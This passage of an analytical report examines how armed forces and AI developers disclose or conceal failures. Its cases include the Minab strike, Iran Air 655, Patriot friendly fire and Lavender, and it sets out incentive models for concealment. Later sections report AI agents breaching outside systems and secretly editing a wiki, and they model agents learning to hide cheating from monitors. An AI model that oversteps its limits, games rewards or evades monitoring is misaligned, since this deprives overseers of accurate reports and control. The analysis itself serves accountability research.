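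Reports about Claude do not settle this either. An August article, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But if the site was already in the database, Claude might have helped rank it or summarise documents about it, or might not have processed it at all. No published report describes anything that Claude produced about the school. Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. In a lawsuit over the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, its lawyers had just cited media reports that the military used its tools in the Iran attack.

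Another version is that Maven should have noticed that the information was out of date. According to Erfan's summary, some Central Command personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may accurately describe what the software was supposed to do, but it doesn't address the concern that military staff thought it did more. If they did, the fault might lie in their training, in how Palantir or the Pentagon had described Maven, or in their own assumptions.

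If AI contributed to the strike, it was most plausibly by letting the military work so fast that people checked less. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Someone with a few minutes for each site has little time to compare old photographs. This explanation is compatible with what officials said in March, because people can miss a human error in the database when faster software leaves them less time to catch it. But the order for a huge opening assault and the loss of civilian-harm staff would also have reduced checking, and no published evidence separates their effects from Maven's.

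Some parts of the story are much better documented than others. Anyone can examine the satellite images of the walls and the video of the Tomahawk, and eight munitions experts reviewed the video for the Washington Post. Cooper, Bryant and Palantir made their statements on the record. Reports about the analyst's note, the officials who knew within hours and the finding of over-reliance on AI all depend on unnamed sources. Reports of Claude's use in Maven also rely mostly on unnamed sources, though they come from several news organisations. Several have also reported the bad database entry, so that detail is fairly reliable unless they all relied on the same few officials. Other outlets that mention the finding of over-reliance on AI are repeating Bloomberg's account.

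The Pentagon's review might show when the school first became a target, what Maven displayed about it, who looked at the entry, how long they spent on it, and whether anyone asked for vetting. Until the Pentagon releases those facts, outsiders can't test claims that AI did or didn't cause the strike.

People on each side also have reasons to prefer their own answer. Blaming human error protects the Pentagon's plans to use more AI, and Palantir's business. Blaming AI may suit officers who approved the target, or a defence secretary who had cut the staff meant to protect civilians, and it helps critics who opposed military AI before the war. These motives don't prove that anyone is lying, but they are a reason to be cautious about anonymous officials' accounts of what the review found. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government won't even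 say which main AI systems it is using in war.

### What has changed since the strike

Central Command does not appear to have announced any change to how it checks targets. The senators asked in July for a list of specific corrective actions, and the Pentagon has not published one.

The only reported fix to the targeting process came from Palantir. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to rule the target out, and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a sign that the software had a gap. But Palantir could also have been sensibly improving a product that had worked as designed, so the change doesn't prove that the company was at fault in February.

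The new functions might have caught the mismatch between the database label and the satellite pictures. But they would be less likely to find a warning like the analyst's 2019 note if it sat in a tool that Maven couldn't search. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws in its databases and their delayed replacement, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts and did not directly address either problem.

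## How accurate have armed forces been about other errors involving automated systems?

Before Minab, officials had also given early accounts of deadly mistakes that did not fit the evidence well. After a US Navy ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, America's top military officer gave the wrong height, speed and route for the plane. In 2021 commanders defended a drone strike in Kabul for nearly three weeks before admitting that it had killed civilians. Officials did better in 2003, acknowledging within days that Patriot missile batteries had hit allied aircraft by mistake, though a full explanation took much longer.

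These cases help to show which kinds of claims tend to be wrong and what it takes to correct them. They can't show how often armed forces' statements are wrong. The cases are known only because somebody exposed an error, and an accurate first statement rarely attracts an inquiry.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once by radar and displays them to the crew. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to. They mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

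Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the flight to the public soon afterwards. A military inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty contradicted most of what Crowe had said. The table combines the comparison in the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* with details from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

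| | Crowe's first account | The inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, and diving | Climbing throughout, and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identity signal | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | The airliner sent a civilian code |

Crowe was partly right about the signal. The Vincennes picked up a military code once, early in the flight, but it didn't come from the airliner. An operator had left the receiver's range setting on the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

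The ship's data tapes showed that Aegis had measured the plane's height correctly. One operator kept calling out that it was descending, while his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led him to fit what he saw to the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain passed on these reports without checking the display in front of him, and the captain had less than a minute to decide.

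Crowe may have been repeating in good faith what the crew had told their superiors, since their report after the shooting contained the same mistake about altitude. But he presented the crew's impressions as facts before anyone had analysed the tapes. The Navy also had a report from the crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, who said after the shooting that they had tracked the plane at a constant 12,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*.

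When the findings leaked, Time reported suspicions in Washington that the Navy was blaming its sailors to protect Aegis, on which its aircraft carriers depended. The evidence mostly supports the inquiry, because the tapes, which recorded the flight second by second, and data from the Sides both showed a normal commercial flight. But the design of the displays was also part of the explanation. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time, and Crowe himself recommended redesigning the displays so that crucial information stood out.

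The Pentagon corrected these errors fairly quickly. The defence secretary approved the findings 47 days after the shootdown, and Crowe listed the crew's mistakes at a news conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crowe still argued that Iran bore the main responsibility and that the false altitude reports had probably not determined the outcome, but General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the reports might have been "pivotal".

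Officials also said in 1988 that the Vincennes had been in international waters when it fired. The Pentagon acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident, in the same week that ABC News and Newsweek challenged the official account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Into U.S. Account of Iran Jet Downing Sought* (1992). The ship's former captain still denied it. The government may have been slower to correct this error because the ship's position weakened the American case against Iran, while the altitude mistake only embarrassed a few sailors.

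### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was Iraqi.

Officials soon admitted that friendly fire was to blame. After the loss of the Tornado, General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said vaguely but correctly that the procedures and electronics for identifying aircraft "broke down somewhere", CBS News reported. Early reports about the F/A-18 conflicted, and some suggested Iraqi fire, but within five days Central Command said that a Patriot had probably hit it, according to another CBS News report.

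The two governments' explanations for the loss of the Tornado and its crew differed more. Both published their findings on 14 May 2004. Central Command blamed a failure in the British plane's transponder, the device that identifies it as friendly, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had failed, but it also found that the criteria programmed into Patriot for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad, and that the battery's rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly plane without a working transponder. FlightGlobal reported that the British also criticised the Patriot crew's training.

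The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the Pentagon, put more of the blame on how the Americans had designed and used their system. It found that the electronic identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries had weak links to the rest of the air defence network. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile barrage, but in Iraq the crews dealt with nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 allied flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

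Even so, the board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", because the batteries had engaged all nine enemy missiles and none of the missiles had caused any damage. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the same war, 18% of engagements, "unacceptable". That percentage matches two allied planes out of 11 targets, with the nine missiles making up the rest. A defence ministry could truthfully publish either assessment.

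The board's full report is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The delay was partly because the head of the command had asked for a review.

Armed forces may find it harder to stay vague about friendly fire than about harm to foreign civilians. They know which of their planes are missing, and an ally that has lost a crew can investigate for itself. Janes reported that when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, US Central Command acknowledged it the same day.

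### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, American personnel watched a white Toyota in Kabul by drone for about eight hours, wrongly concluded that it belonged to Islamic State's Afghan branch, and fired a missile at it. No AI system caused the mistake. The case is a useful comparison with Minab because the same command was responsible, and because commanders defended the strike even though there was no complicated software to confuse them.

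In its first statement, U.S. Central Command (2021) said it had eliminated an imminent threat to Kabul's airport. It added that large secondary explosions indicated explosives in the car, and that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties but was looking into the possibility. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous", according to Good Morning America. In a visual investigation published on 10 September, The New York Times concluded that the dead were civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2021) recounts.

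A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the missile had killed as many as ten civilians, including up to seven children. He said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He apologised and accepted full responsibility.

McKenzie said he ordered an investigation within 24 hours of the strike, so the newspaper did not prompt it, though its reporting probably made it harder for the military to delay. Officials' firm statements during that investigation are harder to excuse. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* summarises documents that The New York Times later obtained. They show that some of those involved suspected civilian deaths about 20 minutes after the strike, and that analysts believed within three hours that three children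 had died. Central Command may have issued its first statement before the analysts reached that view. Milley spoke three days later, but nobody has shown whether he had seen their assessment.

### Could the military tell whether it had used AI?

On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find the targets. Moore said staff had been using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, "to identify where there might be threats".

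The Dallas Express reported that the Pentagon later accepted that an air strike in Iraq in early February had killed one man. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when a missile hit it. The Pentagon had sent his family a letter of condolence in January 2025, but the letter did not explain how he died.

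Airwars asked Central Command whether AI was to blame. A spokesperson said a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

Both answers can be true. If nobody recorded whether staff had used AI, investigators would find no indication of it and would also be unable to rule it out. But most readers who were told that investigators found no indication of AI use would think someone had looked into the question properly. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and has never seen one examine the technology used to select a target.

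The evidence doesn't prove that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. Moore was describing that night's strikes in general, and computer vision may have played no part in the decision to hit the car. The military could have avoided this uncertainty by recording whether AI was used. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs the Maven image-recognition programme, said his agency used AI so routinely that it had introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If such labels stay attached to images and coordinates through to the final target file, investigators of later strikes should be better able to tell whether AI contributed.

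### Israel's replies about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, its sister publication Local Call and The Guardian reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used an AI tool called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. An intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

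The IDF replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to The Washington Times (2024). It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes that reply and compares the two accounts. A few days later, a military spokesman defended Lavender as a way of collecting and analysing information before operations. UPI (2024), reporting his remarks, called Lavender AI software but did not show that he had used that term.

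The IDF's denial is narrower than it first appears. An army can use a list of suspects as a target list without ever calling the people on it confirmed operatives. The IDF said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, but this and the source's account could both be true if analysts did the required check in 20 seconds. The main dispute is over how carefully people reviewed Lavender's output, which the IDF did not address by describing Lavender as a database.

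Outsiders cannot yet settle that dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations, which gives reason to doubt official reassurances. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from a British defence think tank, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the press reports either unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The IDF's statements can't be judged the way Crowe's can, because no inquiry has published records comparable to the Vincennes's tapes.

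### A rogue drone that never existed

Officials can also make an AI failure sound worse than it was. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its human operator for getting in the way of its mission. He was warning against relying too heavily on AI, and the story spread around the world.

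On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a correction to its website. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke", and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* also quotes him saying the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The War Zone added the correction to its report.

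The public has only Hamilton's word for the original story, and only his and the Air Force's for the retraction. The retraction is more believable because withdrawing such a dramatic claim hurt his reputation somewhat. But many people wrongly believed the original story because a senior officer seemed to be admitting something embarrassing, and readers tend to trust admissions more than denials.

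### Why counts of civilian deaths differ

The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, must report to Congress each year on the civilians its operations have killed. According to Singh and Ali (2026), it said in August 2026 that it had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024. All 153 deaths came from three air strikes on Yemen in April 2025, during an eight-week campaign against the Houthi movement. Two outside groups produced higher figures for the whole campaign.

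| Who counted | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, three strikes | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation | 208 | 341 |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 |

Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) gives Mwatana's figures, and Responsible Statecraft gives those of the Yemen Data Project. The Pentagon has acknowledged about 74% of the deaths in one of these counts and 64% in the other. The gap between the official and outside figures is much smaller than the contrast between three strikes and a whole campaign might suggest.

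Part of the gap may close, because the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* lists 15 more incidents in Yemen that the Department of War was still assessing in February 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) puts the total under investigation at 18, including three in Somalia.

The methods also differ. Mwatana's staff visited several of the sites and interviewed 59 people, including survivors, relatives and witnesses. The Pentagon did neither for the three Yemen strikes, because it considered the area too contested. It relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources, and it has flight and targeting records that Mwatana lacks. The Pentagon counts a case if it is "more likely than not" that its forces harmed civilians. That test is not especially demanding, but staff may never apply it to a report that lacks a date or precise location, or that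 they can't match to a US operation.

The Pentagon and its critics also disagree about who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon leaves out people it considers to have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. It also recorded no civilian casualties from its 2025 strikes on boats that it said were smuggling drugs, while a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft says those strikes killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon doesn't deny that people died on the boats, so a more accurate count of the dead wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

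The Pentagon's report also contains a simple mistake. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada on 28 April, but the accompanying text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The table is probably right, because only its figures add up to the published totals. The text's figures would make the year's death toll 132.

Official counts of civilian deaths can rise years later. In the same report, the Pentagon acknowledged that a 2018 operation in Iraq killed eight civilians and that a strike in Somalia that year killed a teenage boy. It had already acknowledged two other deaths from the Somali strike. It reopened that assessment after civil society groups supplied new information, and its staff re-examined the video and interviewed more people.

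## What do companies and governments gain or lose by reporting a failure?

An organisation that discovers a failure in its AI system can report it and accept the consequences, or keep quiet and risk something worse if outsiders find out. A simple model of this choice needs three quantities: D, the cost of disclosing the failure; C, the cost if outsiders discover that the organisation hid it; and q, the chance that they do. Concealment costs q × C on average, so an organisation that cares only about its own interests will conceal the failure when

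q × C < D

Suppose an organization loses 10 (D) if it discloses a failure and 40 (C) if it is caught concealing one. With a 10% chance of discovery, concealment leads to an average loss of 4, which is less than the loss from disclosure. At 50% the average loss rises to 20, so disclosure is the better option. The two losses are equal at 25%.

| Cost of disclosure (D) | Cost of discovery (C) | Concealment pays if the chance of discovery is |
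|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | below 25% |
| 10 | 20 | below 50% |
| 10 | 100 | below 10% |
| 5 | 40 | below 12.5% |
| 10 | 8 | anything, even 100% |

A company or government can have reason to hide a failure even when the failure is certain to come out. Hiding it usually makes the damage worse, but the same news can do less damage later, for instance after an election or a product launch.

The model leaves out people who report failures because they think reporting is right. It also treats the organisation as one person, but a manager who would lose their job over a disclosure may hide the failure even if the company would be better off reporting it.

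Data on cyberattacks give a rough idea of how D and C compare. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. Over the following month, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% when a company promptly disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% when outsiders discovered one it had hidden. If the whole difference were a punishment for hiding, C would be about five times D, and concealment would pay when the chance of discovery was below about 20%. But the hidden attacks were also more severe, so disclosing them would have cost more than 0.72%, and the break-even point is probably higher. Amir and his colleagues estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

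Raising the penalty for hiding a failure can reduce disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by the economist Ronald Dye, in which a seller who hides bad news must later compensate buyers for overpaying. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about what the seller has left out, so they pay more when the seller stays silent, which gives the seller more reason to do so. A fine paid to the state would presumably not have this effect, because it would not compensate the buyers.

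### A hidden incident that came out

OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is the best documented case of a developer keeping an agent incident from the public in 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* cites four people who said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into the wider pattern but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI said the claim about its legal team was false.

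OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, and Hugging Face as a conventional security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted this distinction as real, since the wiki looked to OpenAI more like a research finding. OpenAI may not have hidden the wiki incident from every authority. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

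In August, OpenAI probably expected disclosure to hurt it, because a second admission would have prolonged the scandal over the first. It may also have thought discovery was unlikely, because the site was dormant and in German. But the agents had left more than 15,000 public edits, and two researchers found them by searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

The harm to OpenAI from the discovery is harder to judge. The blogger thezvi, who had praised the company for its prompt disclosure in July, called the decision to stay silent "a very, very bad call" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*). Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of cases like Hugging Face. He promised hearings if his party won the House. Yet OpenAI released Astra at about the same time, and it is unclear whether the company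 lost any customers over the affair.

The discovery also made it riskier to hide other incidents. Volunteers soon found more sites, as Axios reported, and OpenAI disclosed many more cases later in September. This fits the model, although OpenAI was already reviewing its old records. Incidents can also come out through leaks, which OpenAI may have made less likely. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three staff for allegedly sharing information with an outside AI safety group. Other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to outsiders, whatever those three had shared.

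### What silence tells outsiders

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that organisations can be expected to disclose even bad news, even if no law requires it. Imagine four companies that had 0, 2, 4 and 6 serious incidents last year. The public knows these four numbers but not which company each belongs to, and each company can prove its own number at no cost. If all four stay silent, the public will assume that each had the average, 3. The company with none will therefore publish its number. The average for the other three is now 4, so the company with 2 publishes too. That leaves an average of 5, so the company with 4 also publishes, and everyone can work out that the last company had 6.

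This process is called unravelling, and it works only if outsiders know that each company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers often withhold information anyway. According to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), Dye's work and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon showed that unravelling may fail if the public is unsure whether a company has any information, because a company with bad news can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that a company that really has nothing to report can't prove it.

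AI developers fit Dye's description well. Anthropic said nothing in May 2026 about its models' break-ins because it had not discovered them, and no outsider could have known whether it was unaware of them or hiding them. A developer can protect itself by not looking for incidents, since it can then honestly say it knows of none. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn of a similar problem in law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and nobody sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do them badly or skip them.

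Unravelling can also stop early if disclosure is costly, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). It depends, too, on the public being suspicious of silence, and people often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI news get little such feedback, because when an incident stays hidden, they never find out that they were wrong to trust the silence.

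Readers can calculate how much a developer's silence should reassure them. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have a serious incident in a given year, and the other 70 say nothing.

| Share of incidents reported | Silent developers | Of these, had an incident | Chance that a silent developer had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Half | 85 | 15 | About 18% |
| 90% | 73 | 3 | About 4% |

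If p is the original chance of an incident and r is the share reported, the chance after silence is:

p × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p × r)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has had an incident. If developers report half of their incidents, the chance is still 18% when the developer has reported nothing. A reader who believes that developers report 90% will put it at only 4%. Nobody knows what share of AI incidents developers report, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

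In this calculation, silence is slight evidence that a developer has had no incident, because developers with no incident stay silent too. In the unravelling argument they don't, so silence suggests that a developer is hiding one. Suppose an outside auditor could certify 90% of those 70 developers as free of serious incidents. If the developers that had incidents still reported only half of them, 22 developers would be silent, and 15 of those, or 68%, would be hiding something. Certification would make silence look suspicious even if it uncovered no hidden incidents.

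### What companies weigh

Legal liability is probably the strongest reason for a company not to report a failure. Amir and his colleagues say that lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyberattack almost automatically. They suspect that many companies stay silent for this reason, though companies usually say the attack was too minor to matter. After OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation. The penalties for breaking disclosure laws can be small by comparison. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher contrasts the maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

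Fear of lawsuits can encourage disclosure too, because a company that hides a failure may also be sued for hiding it. In the cyberattack study, the companies that disclosed were more likely to be in high-tech industries, where the risk of litigation is greater. They also had better governance and more financial analysts following them.

Customers may leave or demand stronger safeguards after an incident. *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”*, an opinion piece from the technology advisory firm Forrester, argued that the OpenAI and Anthropic reports had changed what responsible AI requires. If buyers follow such advice, the companies that disclosed failures will probably face the hardest questions first. But customers also need warnings to protect their own systems, and would have good reason to leave a supplier that hid a danger from them.

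Investors care about the costs of admitting a failure, including product delays. Gallagher cites an argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing companies behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. If Hermle and Leicht are right, executives will hesitate to report a failure that might force them to stop training. An investor who plans to stay for years, however, has reason to want to hear about a small failure before it grows.

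Disclosure can also bring regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials were calling for new scrutiny of the industry after a series of admissions. Rules can influence both whether a company reports an event and how it classifies it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said that the policy's danger thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Thresholds for reporting incidents could create the same pressure, and staff could respond, without lying, by treating doubtful cases as minor.

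The drawbacks of reporting are harder to accept when rivals stay silent. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, surveyed nine AI companies for its safety index, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Three of those four received failing grades, so silence has some disadvantages too, although the reviewers graded companies on much more than their survey answers.

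Disclosing an incident gets easier once others have done so. In early August, Meta became the third major developer to reveal that one of its models had breached another company's systems during testing, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The public had already heard two similar stories, so Meta probably drew less attention than OpenAI had. Meta would also have had difficulty keeping the incident secret, because the reported cause was a mistake by Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's cases.

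Rivals can also learn from a report. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. A public warning lets others strengthen their defences, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, which may prompt a competitor to speed up its research. Laboratories with the most advanced projects lose the most from this, so in the model they withhold warnings more often.

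Paying laboratories to report does not remove the problem. Ding finds that within a certain range, a larger reward brings more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. The larger reward persuades advanced laboratories to report, so the rival has more reason to react to a warning that might come from one of them. The result is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. But the reasoning could apply to incidents too, since rivals learn what a developer can build when its agent breaks into another company's servers.

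### What governments weigh

Governments that report a failure risk legal and electoral harm, but the people who decide what to publish may care most about when the news comes out. A minister who expects an unfavourable report to come out eventually can still gain by delaying it until after an election. That would explain the reported plan by Pete Hegseth's advisers to withhold the Minab review until after the midterms. The possibility of a war-crimes case would remain after the election, which gives officials a reason to avoid a formal admission indefinitely.

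Defence ministries also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A full account of how staff chose a target could reveal to an enemy which sensors and intelligence sources they used. Secrecy also makes a failure less likely to be discovered, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a ministry is protecting its methods or hiding a failure. Ministries can often publish the finding and leave out the methods. In 2021, for example, Central Command admitted that it had killed civilians in Kabul but did not release everything its drones had recorded.

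Civilian officials also withhold information. In August the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating AI models, even though it had reviewed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to a headline in Nolan's Fortune article. Without the criteria, outsiders would find it hard to judge an official statement that a model had passed.

Alliances can give a government reasons to disclose a failure or to hide it. A government gains little by denying a failure when an ally can run its own inquiry, as Britain did after the Patriot shootdown. But if the mistake came from intelligence that an ally had supplied, publishing the cause might embarrass the ally or make it less willing to share intelligence in future.

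Governments both buy and promote AI, and Axios notes that companies which once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. A dissatisfied customer would normally complain about a faulty product, but a ministry that has told its parliament that AI makes its forces faster and more accurate would be questioning its own judgement if it complained. The buyer and the seller may therefore both prefer to keep a failure quiet. By contrast, evidence that models misbehave supports the case for the work of a public body whose job is to look for dangers in AI, such as AISI.

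Officials may not know how the public will react to a disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the example of a politician who is considering publishing old tax returns but can't tell whether voters would prefer a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one that explains a small tax bill. Similarly, if a ministry revealed AI's part in a military strike, people might blame the software, the officers who relied on it, or the minister who bought it. This uncertainty alone isn't enough to prevent unravelling, the process in which people take silence as bad news and so nearly everyone ends up disclosing, but it makes silence more attractive.

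### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers sometimes benefit from making their AI sound dangerous. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. Ding quotes Sam Altman calling the announcement "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competing company and had a motive to say so, but a true warning can still work as an advertisement. Investors and customers who read that a model can break into well-protected systems may conclude that it would also do their own work well. Readers can therefore look for evidence that a company would be unlikely to publish as advertising, such as failed attempts, the help the model received, and the defences that stopped it.

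People can also blame a machine for their own decisions. In OpenAI's case, people had switched off safeguards and let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and headlines about rogue AI draw attention away from those choices. Forrester's article argues that the models in the July incidents "did what they were told" and had not gone rogue, but this goes too far in OpenAI's case. Forrester claims that OpenAI put no limits on the method, but the prompt, as METR summarised it, told agents to use only the specified flaw.

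The explanation an organisation prefers depends partly on what it has to protect. A developer sells the model, so it may prefer to blame a configuration error that its engineers can fix, as Anthropic first did in July. An army that uses someone else's software may find it easier to blame the software. An explanation is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the organisation giving it.

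### Penalties that teach AI models to hide

Developers' reports also depend on what their monitors can detect, and some AI models may learn to avoid detection. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, November 2026) models what happens when a developer uses training to penalise cheating by AI agents. The paper, which is about agents rather than companies, treats training as a form of selection in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common.

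In the model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task is impossible. Success earns a reward of 1, and each kind of effort reduces the agent's payoff. The developer adds a penalty that takes away the reward whenever its monitor detects cheating. In an example with invented numbers, honest work reduces the payoff by 0.2, cheating reduces it by 0.05, and hiding the cheating reduces it by another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating.

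| Behaviour | Average payoff before the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Honest work on a task that can be solved | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |

The penalty stops cheating on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, because honest work now earns the most reward. On impossible tasks, the agent switches from open to concealed cheating. It also conceals its cheating when it is only unsure, in this example whenever it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the task is impossible. To stop concealed cheating on impossible tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it. Until then, the monitor would raise fewer alerts, and the developer might sincerely announce that it had fixed the problem.

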